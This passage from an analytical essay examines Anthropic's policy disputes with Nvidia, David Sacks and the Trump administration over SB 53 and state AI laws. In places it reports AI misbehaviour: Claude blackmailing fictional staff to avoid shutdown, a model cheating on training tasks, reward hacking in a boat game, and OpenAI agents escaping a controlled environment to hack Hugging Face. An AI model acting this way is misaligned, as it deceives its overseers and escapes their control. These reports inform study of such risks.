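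Amodei had forecast that the most advanced systems would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Huang treated this as something Amodei wanted. If the forecast is right, few companies will be able to build such systems, whatever the law is. Amodei had also written that the cost of reaching any given level of ability was falling fast, which helps newcomers who are content to be a year or so behind.

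The claim about jobs was exaggerated, since four out of five people in the labor force would still be working at 20 percent unemployment. Amodei had also drawn a different conclusion from his forecast, that governments should warn workers, consider retraining programs and tax companies like his. Huang did disagree with him about what AI would do to employment. He expected AI to change every job and make some obsolete, but also to create many, because companies that become more productive hire more people. That has often been true. Amodei worried that this change would come too fast, and in too many occupations at once, for people to move into new work.

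Huang's alternative was open development. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said. This was his best point, because Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a model or examine it in full. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the company's own account of how safe Claude is. Amodei later called open source a "red herring". He argued that downloading a model does not let anyone read its reasoning the way programmers read source code, and that somebody still has to pay to run it. That explains why he was not worried about competition from free models, but it doesn't answer Huang, since researchers can run experiments on a downloaded model that they cannot run on Claude. The strongest reason for keeping weights private is that a developer who discovers that a released model is dangerous cannot take it back.

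### The moratorium on state AI laws

While Huang was accusing Anthropic of wanting to shut out competitors, Congress was debating a moratorium that would have barred US states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans had put it into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explained that the Senate's version tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband funding as leverage.

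Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times op-ed on June 5. He accepted that companies had reason to fear inconsistent state laws, but called the proposal "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

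He wanted Congress to adopt a federal transparency standard that would make developers of the most powerful models publish how they test for serious risks and what they do to reduce them (Edwards, 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*). Developers would not need anyone's approval before releasing a model. The proposal was close to what Anthropic had asked California for in 2024, but it left out the liability clause.

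The standard would have required by law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did voluntarily. In the comments on Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025), one reader wrote that companies want regulation once they are big because it blocks competitors. Another summarized the idea as "Don't let anyone do anything we wouldn't do." The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule burdens the firms that already follow it least. But publishing a testing policy is not expensive or slow, so requiring it would not keep a start-up out.

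Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is harder to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. The moratorium would have spared Anthropic from state regulation for a decade, including any successor to SB 1047. Microsoft and Meta, both far larger, wanted it to pass. Anthropic may have hoped for a federal law on its own terms, or for a reputation that appeals to cautious business customers. But opposing the moratorium was an indirect way to burden competitors, since nobody knew which laws the states would pass.

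Over the last weekend in June, Senator Ted Cruz, who had proposed the Senate version of the moratorium, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a weaker, five-year version. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day later. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quoted her complaint that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI while the states had succeeded. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

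The lopsided count exaggerates how many senators had opposed the idea, since Cruz voted to strip it once the compromise had collapsed. Amodei was on the winning side, but Anthropic's influence on the result is hard to see in the surviving record of the debate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted his op-ed, but he was one voice among ten. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), the Republicans who objected valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing internet grants. Those reasons have little to do with bioweapons or runaway AI.

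### "An outrageous lie"

Amodei answered Huang at length in a *Big Technology Podcast* interview released on July 30. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, said that critics such as Huang believed Amodei wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei replied, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).

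Amodei said Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others feel pressure to copy it. His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's written commitment to take stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and Amodei said this helped people at other companies who wanted something similar, because they could tell their bosses that Anthropic was already doing it. A company that wanted to be the only one building AI would have little reason to help its competitors look responsible. But nobody copies a company that has fallen behind, so the strategy gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay near the front as well as a commercial one.

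Earlier in the interview, Kantrowitz had asked about Amodei's father, Riccardo, who died in 2006 after a long illness. Within about four years, a new treatment raised the cure rate for the disease from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent. Amodei was a physics graduate student at Princeton when his father died, and the death helped persuade him to switch to biology. He later moved to AI because he thought biology was too complicated for human researchers to work out on their own.

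"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said. He said he understood better than almost anyone the harm a few years' delay could do, and that people who cheered for acceleration on Twitter had no moral credibility to call him one. He said he was warning about risks "so that we don't have to slow down". He also distanced himself from people he considered real doomers, who say they can prove that nobody can build AI safely, and called their arguments "gobbledygook".

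*Machines of Loving Grace* had already explained the benefits, but a critic can dismiss it as advertising. The "doomer" label is partly an accusation that the person does not care about people waiting for a cure, and Amodei's story of losing a parent does more to rebut that than a list of future cures. The story also has some independent support. Amodei changed fields long before he had an AI company to promote, and Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, told Big Technology in *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that the loss had shaped his life.

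The story is good evidence that Amodei wants the benefits soon. It doesn't show that he is right about the dangers or who would gain from the laws he supports, because a grieving son can misjudge a risk or favor a rule that happens to help his company. Like the forecasts in his essay, the story can even support people who want to go faster, so Amodei still needed an argument about risk.

He gave part of one in the interview. He saw no evidence that AI was impossible to control, and said developers were getting better at controlling it with each model. But if models were a few years more advanced and the methods for controlling them had not improved, he would "definitely" call for slowing down a lot. His opposition to a slowdown in 2025 therefore depended on progress in safety research. He also put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 to 25 percent, in which case,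 he said, his warnings would look silly.

Nvidia maintained its criticism, and its spokesperson told Kantrowitz that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic. The spokesperson did not name a law or proposal that would do this, and Anthropic's transparency standard was not a ban on open models. OpenAI also criticized those who say AI is "too risky for anyone but themselves to develop safely", the same belief that Huang had attributed to Amodei.

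### What each company stood to gain

Nvidia had an obvious financial interest. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a news report from later in the dispute, said the company could sell up to $50 billion of AI chips to China over the following year. It also said Nvidia's lobbyists blamed "A.I. doomers" for the limits, although Republicans had proposed them. Nvidia benefits from open models too, because every company that runs its own copy needs chips.

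Anthropic had less money directly at stake but several reasons to favor export controls. The controls hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, whose R1 cost about one-fortieth as much to use as comparable models. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may also become cheaper or easier to get for American buyers, including Anthropic. Anthropic's two largest corporate backers at the time, Amazon and Google, design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

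The timing of the January essay is also awkward for Amodei. Anthropic was raising $3.5 billion when DeepSeek's model alarmed investors. Big Technology reported that Amodei persuaded the lead investor, Lightspeed, that DeepSeek was not the threat it seemed, and that the firm wired $1 billion on the day Nvidia's shares plunged. He published the essay that same week, telling the public that claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were greatly overstated. He may well have believed this, but he also needed to convince investors of it.

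Amodei's stated reason for the controls, fear of powerful authoritarian states, was also in tension with Anthropic's talks that summer to raise money from investors from Gulf monarchies. In an internal message that Wired obtained, he wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Taking money from dictators differs from supplying them with chips, but it weakens an argument that depends on keeping the gains from AI in democracies.

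On November 18, 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion in the same deal, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Much of Nvidia's money could therefore come back to it as sales. The companies made the deal even though Huang had accused Anthropic of wanting AI to itself and Amodei had accused Huang of lying.

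The argument over chips continued after the deal. In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, Amodei called the idea "crazy" in an interview at Davos and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Huang renewed his criticism of AI pessimists the same month.

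## Jack Clark's speech, David Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply (September to December 2025)

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. SB 53 is a transparency rule that makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but does not require approval before a release. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, while OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it".

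Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder and its head of policy, who had just published a speech about why AI frightened him.

### Clark's speech

Clark gave the speech in early October at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom and feared they were creatures, but would turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair. He said that in 2025 humanity is the child, but the light now reveals real creatures, by which he meant today's AI systems and their successors. He said some people were spending tremendous amounts of money to persuade the public that AI is only a tool, whereas he called it "a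 real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

In a preamble to the published text, Clark wrote that his argument, despite the word "creature", did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He was scared because nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside them. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's test report on its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a jump in signs of "situational awareness". The model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, which Clark compared to a hammer coming off the production line and saying that it is a hammer.

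Clark called himself a "true technology optimist", by which he meant someone who expects that people can build artificial general intelligence, that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it might arrive soon. Pessimists, in his terms, think it is impossible. He said he had come to this view reluctantly, after a decade of watching new abilities appear as developers added computing power. He recalled phoning Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right.

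By this definition, even someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2030 is an optimist, because they expect it to become very capable. Clark's own optimism was mostly about how far and how fast AI would advance. He also said he was optimistic about getting AI to work with people and for them, though success wasn't certain. But he said almost nothing about what the technology would be good for, whereas Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* had listed cures for cancer and mental illness.

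He gave two main reasons for his fear. One was that AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not intend. In 2016, he and Amodei wrote about an AI system that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing video game. It kept circling through the same target, hitting walls and catching fire each time, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought a language model rewarded for seeming helpful had the same problem. He gave the example of a friend who, during manic episodes, announces plans to sell everything and start a new life. Clark tells him to get some sleep, but a chatbot might tell him he is absolutely right.

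The other reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors. Coding tools were speeding up the labs' developers and writing significant parts of the software used to train future models. Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI. He speculated that a self-aware system might one day have its own ideas about how it should be designed. He acknowledged that no system did this in 2025 and said only that he couldn't rule it out. The recording of the boat is much better evidence because anyone can watch it, but it shows only that a badly chosen reward produces bad behavior in a simple game.

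Clark ended by asking AI companies to listen more. He described a dream that a schoolteacher related to his wife had had about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car that would not move. He wanted people to tell the labs what worried them and to demand information about it. He told those anxious about jobs, "Force us to share economic data", and suggested similar demands for data on mental health and child safety, and for details about AI systems that do not do what their developers want. These requests went well beyond SB 53, which deals only with catastrophic risks.

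Clark also predicted a crisis, and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He was arguing for disclosure rules to be in place before the crisis came, though the remark sounds like a plan to exploit a panic when quoted alone. He said later that he wanted to avoid the reactive, restrictive regulation he thought had befallen the nuclear industry.

The speech was probably easier to attack because it left out AI's benefits. A reader who disliked Anthropic could take nearly all of it as either scaremongering or advertising, and 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took it as both, calling it "self-serving sci-fi speculation". Still, a paragraph about curing cancer would hardly have satisfied Sacks, who was angry about state laws. Amodei had published a whole essay on AI's benefits, and Jensen Huang attacked him anyway. Lee (2025),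 *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, a Bloomberg column, presents Sacks's post as the result of frustration that had been building for months.

### Sacks's charge and the people who joined in

On October 14, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He added that the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

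Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing, because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said Anthropic had supported a state law only because Congress had not acted.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, supported Sacks, writing of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accusing safety groups of using their influence in California to sneak in laws for the whole country. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed one of Sacks's later posts with a single word.

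Anthropic's best-known defender was Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, who called the company "one of the good guys". He disclosed at the time that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to xAI. Sacks replied by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump.

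Sacks then moved from regulatory capture to a different charge. He wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states such as California. A company can want to burden its competitors without caring about a chatbot's politics, and SB 53 has no provision on the political content of a model's answers. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic, noting that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. He said the company had deliberately portrayed itself as a foe of the administration.

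The original post's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state bills looks wrong, and outsiders can check it more easily than the rest of the post. State legislatures were already considering hundreds of AI bills in 2024, when Anthropic was asking California to weaken SB 1047. Gizmodo found little evidence that the company was single-handedly causing states to regulate AI. Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total, but OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Silicon Valley firms had also put more than $100 million into new political committees to promote AI before the 2026 elections.

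404 Media wrote that many critics of the AI industry would agree with Sacks that frightening talk makes labs look more valuable and helps them shape regulation. But it found the argument less convincing coming from Sacks, because he worked for the president and Musk had also used his connection to Trump. Sacks did have a conflict of interest, though that doesn't determine whether he was right.

### Amodei's statement of October 21

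A week after the post, Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that inaccurate claims about the company's policies had recently increased, but did not name Sacks or Clark.

Amodei began and ended his reply by citing Vice President JD Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the country should maximize the good and minimize the bad. Amodei wrote that this perfectly captured Anthropic's view. This was clever because it let him disagree with Sacks while agreeing with a more senior White House official. But almost anyone could accept Vance's statement without committing to any particular law. Vance had also told a summit in Paris in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

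Amodei then listed Anthropic's work for the government. In July the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, had awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Anthropic was also offering Claude to federal agencies for $1, and its models ran on classified networks. This work is good evidence that the company was not refusing to work with the administration. Google, OpenAI and xAI received defense agreements of the same size that summer, so Anthropic's agreement was not a sign of special trust. The money was also not very important to Anthropic, since spread evenly over two years it came to about 1.4 percent of the $7 billion in annual sales that Amodei reported.

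He wrote that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic had done so in July, but in the same response it said the plan should have done more on transparency, and it objected to renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

Amodei said that Anthropic had respectfully disagreed with a single amendment to Trump's tax bill, the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate had voted the amendment down, and he was right that Anthropic was far from alone in opposing it. But the amendment would have banned state AI laws for ten years, and his description made the disagreement with Sacks sound smaller than it was.

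Amodei answered the charge about start-ups by saying that tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. That is convincing for start-ups that build products on Claude, but less convincing for those that train their own large models, because they compete with Anthropic. His stronger argument was that SB 53 exempted small companies, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

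Amodei also wrote that the real danger to American leadership was selling China chips it could not make itself, and he cited two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who agreed. He did not mention that the administration had approved such sales in July. He said that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales of its services to Chinese-controlled companies, giving up significant revenue. A company that cared only about money would not do this unless it expected to gain something larger in return. But Amodei did not say how much revenue Anthropic had given up.

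The last part of the reply answered the accusation of "woke AI". Amodei cited a January study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most other major providers' models. He also cited a Stanford study in which people rated many other companies' models as more biased. These studies are good evidence against the claim that Claude was uniquely biased, but they tested older models than the ones Anthropic was selling in October. For the newer models, he relied on Anthropic's own tests. He conceded that no model is perfectly balanced in every reply, because the way models learn is not well understood and developers never fully control the output. Clark's main point had been the same, though he had described AI as a creature.

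Anthropic's emphasis changed within a week. Clark had talked about fear, loss of control and the need to force companies to disclose, while Amodei talked about medicine, revenue, defense work and American leadership. Amodei named no catastrophic risk, even when he described SB 53, a law meant to prevent such disasters. His reply made Anthropic sound less alarmist, but it didn't defend Clark's speech or answer the charge that the company exaggerates danger.

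Although Anthropic's tone changed, Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) judged that the company was keeping the positions it had always held, but that the public argument was forcing it to do damage control.

### Who has to obey SB 53

Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million and so applies only to the very largest AI companies. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is a little more complicated. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* called this a profit threshold, but the cutoff is based on revenue. A profit test would have exempted Anthropic and OpenAI, which were losing money.

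The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up controlled by a big company can therefore count as large even if its own sales are small.

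The law places the most requirements on large frontier developers, which must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of any risks from using their models internally.

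Some duties apply to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. They must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

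Suppose there are three developers. A large lab has $7 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A start-up has $50 million in revenue and has raised enough money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. An efficient company has $2 billion in revenue but has never used more than 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model.

| Requirement under SB 53 | Large lab | Start-up | Efficient company |
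|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about new frontier models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protect whistleblowers on safety teams | Yes | Yes | No |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No | No |

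Amodei was therefore right about the safety framework but wrong about the law as a whole, which gives the start-up four duties. Those duties are light, and the state can't seek the law's civil penalties from it, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the start-up and recover legal fees.

The start-up would also have to be very well funded to come under the law. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching the law's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with that much to spend can also afford to publish a page of basic facts. Small companies that don't train frontier models, including almost all of Anthropic's start-up customers, have no duties under the law.

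Oddly, the efficient company has no duties because it used too little computing power, even though it has forty times the start-up's revenue and its model might be more capable.

### Was SB 53 regulatory capture?

Anthropic did not originate SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and the California Legislature lists its outside sponsors as three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In July he expanded it into a transparency law, drawing on recommendations by the experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Days later, the Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

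The company did have some influence, since by Amodei's account it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, has since joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. His hiring does not show that the company shaped the group's advice, but it is relevant to the question of capture.

Krishnan's complaint fits the record better than Sacks's. Advocacy groups did sponsor the bill, and it did spread beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, credits it with inspiring similar rules in New York and Illinois. Cuéllar cowrote the report before joining Anthropic. But "sneak" is the wrong word for a bill that spent nearly nine months in public view and passed by a wide margin, and legislators in the other two states had to vote for their own laws.

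The costs fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and they are small for companies of that size. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.014 percent of the large lab's revenue. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a careful lawyer can avoid promising much.

Anthropic probably gained a modest advantage from SB 53. It already published a safety policy and detailed test reports, and a developer can meet the law's reporting requirement by including the required facts in such reports. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough. The law slightly raises rivals' costs by making the less forthcoming companies disclose more and by making it harder for a competitor to quietly drop its safety commitments to release a model sooner. The second effect would help Anthropic if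 it intended to keep its own commitments.

Anthropic accepted a legal risk it could have avoided when it endorsed SB 53, which lets the attorney general sue the company if it breaks its safety policy, previously a voluntary promise. The political consequences were probably worse. OpenAI stayed out of the way until the bill had passed, while Anthropic endorsed it and then had to defend itself against the president's AI adviser. A purely cynical firm that already met most of the requirements would have let others do the lobbying. The endorsement is therefore evidence of sincerity, but not proof, because it may also have helped Anthropic's reputation with customers.

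A more serious capture argument is that the industry made the law too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions in the bill after lobbying by technology companies. The final law resembles what Anthropic had asked for in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. Developers write their own safety plans, there is no new agency for frontier models, and the deadline for reporting most incidents is 15 days instead of 72 hours.

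But the law leaves out the liability clause, the most demanding part of that letter. The company got most of the flexibility it wanted without the liability it had offered in return. If this was capture, it was what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, since the law still does some good.

### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's computing threshold, and some far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

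The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that cites McCandlish's clarification (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). This matters because SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another commenter there thought Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26.

Anthropic is partly in the position of the efficient company in the example. A Claude model below SB 53's compute threshold is not a "frontier model" under the law, however capable it is. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it remains a large frontier developer and must still have a safety framework. But the framework and the published risk assessments have to cover only its frontier models. For other models, the law encourages companies to report safety incidents but doesn't require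 it.

The number of computing operations used to train a model is a worse measure of its capability than it used to be. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that when EU officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 percent of the total computing power, and increasing that computing power reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also improve models with synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. SB 53 does not specify whether the computing power used to produce the larger model counts toward the smaller one's total.

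Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei had estimated for training costs, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the law would need about 2.5 × 10^25 a year later.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. At Amodei's rate, that would make up for about 20 months of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another measure, how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This tracks ability more directly than computing power does, but it doesn't capture anything a model learns later from reinforcement learning.

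The disclosure weakens the claim that Anthropic supported SB 53 to burden its competitors, because the law covered fewer of Anthropic's models than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic had also called 10^26 a starting point in 2025 and later told regulators that the number was too high, which counts against the objection that it backed a threshold it knew it could stay under. McCandlish said a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, since the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't check that comparison because other labs keep their training compute totals secret. McCandlish also said that publishing the information had a competitive downside.

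In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face. California officials said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on computing power, but its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. An incident must involve either death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Lowering the computing-power threshold might not be enough, because a serious break-in that injures nobody could fall outside this definition even if the model used 10^27 operations.

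Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen his original bill, SB 1047. But that bill would have used the same 10^26 threshold, so it would have had the same problem with efficient models. SB 53 does at least require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### The December executive order

The White House still moved against state AI laws after Amodei's statement. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace "50 discordant State ones". Like Sacks, Trump argued that differing state rules were especially hard on start-ups.

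Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the most burdensome laws, and states with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on states not passing or enforcing such laws. Sacks, as special adviser for AI and crypto, would be consulted on most of these steps and would help write a bill for Congress to override conflicting state laws. The bill was to leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most questions about data centers, and the states' own use of AI.

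The only state law Trump specifically criticized was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers. He did not mention Anthropic, California or SB 53, but he told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law.

One part of the order came close to what Anthropic had wanted. Trump told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But Amodei wanted states to keep their laws until such a standard existed, while Trump wanted to start challenging them before then.

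The order did not repeal SB 53, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. To stop California from enforcing the law, the administration would need a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

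## A second essay, a Pentagon dispute and renewed attacks (January to May 2026)

Amodei's October statement named no catastrophic risks, but on January 26, 2026, he published an essay of about 20,000 words that was almost entirely about them. *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses AI systems that turn on people, engineered plagues, dictators armed with AI, and mass unemployment. A month later, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

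### The essay that came second

Amodei took his title from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. He wrote that *Machines of Loving Grace* had described a civilization that made it to adulthood, and that he now wanted to describe the dangerous passage before it. He warned that the powerful AI he had earlier described curing diseases could also help a terrorist spread them.

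He published a long, hopeful essay 15 months before the gloomy one, which helps him answer the charge that he is a doomer who sees only harm. If he had published them in the opposite order, the hopeful essay might have looked like a retreat after criticism. He also wrote in a footnote that prophecies of doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of salvation.

The order of the two essays affects only people who know both, and many news readers probably didn't. Headlines about the second essay focused on its warnings, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026).

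Amodei, who had said in 2025 that being called a doomer made him angry, now used the word "doomerism" about other people. He meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He said that some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this caused a backlash, and by 2026 politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities just as the real danger was getting closer.

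This let Anthropic agree with its critics that doomers exist and do harm, while denying that it was one of them. But it also lent the company's authority to a label that those critics use much more loosely than Amodei does.

### Five dangers and a few rules

Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. A national security adviser would have five worries. The country might have hostile goals of its own. It might work for terrorists, or for a dictator or company trying to seize power. Even a peaceful country might put huge numbers of people elsewhere out of work, and its inventions might disrupt society in ways nobody foresaw.

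On hostile goals, Amodei argued against two camps. One says AI systems will not do anything dangerous unprompted, because developers train them to follow instructions. He answered with Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it ways to do so. It cheated and then misbehaved in other ways. Amodei described it as acting as if it had decided it must be a "bad person". Researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped them understand the tasks. Critics often call such tests artificial, but Amodei said this one used real training environments.

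The other camp says that training will inevitably produce AI systems that seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Amodei replied that people mistake this vague argument for proof. He makes the more modest claim that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons and that some of these behaviors will persist. Some of those will be destructive, at first to individuals and perhaps eventually to everyone. On this view, a catastrophe is possible but not necessarily probable.

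He was most worried about biological weapons. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Outsiders have to take that estimate largely on trust. He thought the best objection to this concern was that the disturbed people most likely to want a massacre may not have the patience for months of laboratory work.

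Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers about bioweapons. They account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Amodei feared that companies would drop their classifiers to save money, and thought the solution might eventually be a law. Such a law would protect the public if he is right about the danger, but it would also take a cost advantage away from Anthropic's less careful rivals. Anthropic could support it to protect the public or to hurt those rivals, and the theory of raising rivals' costs doesn't help distinguish the two motives here.

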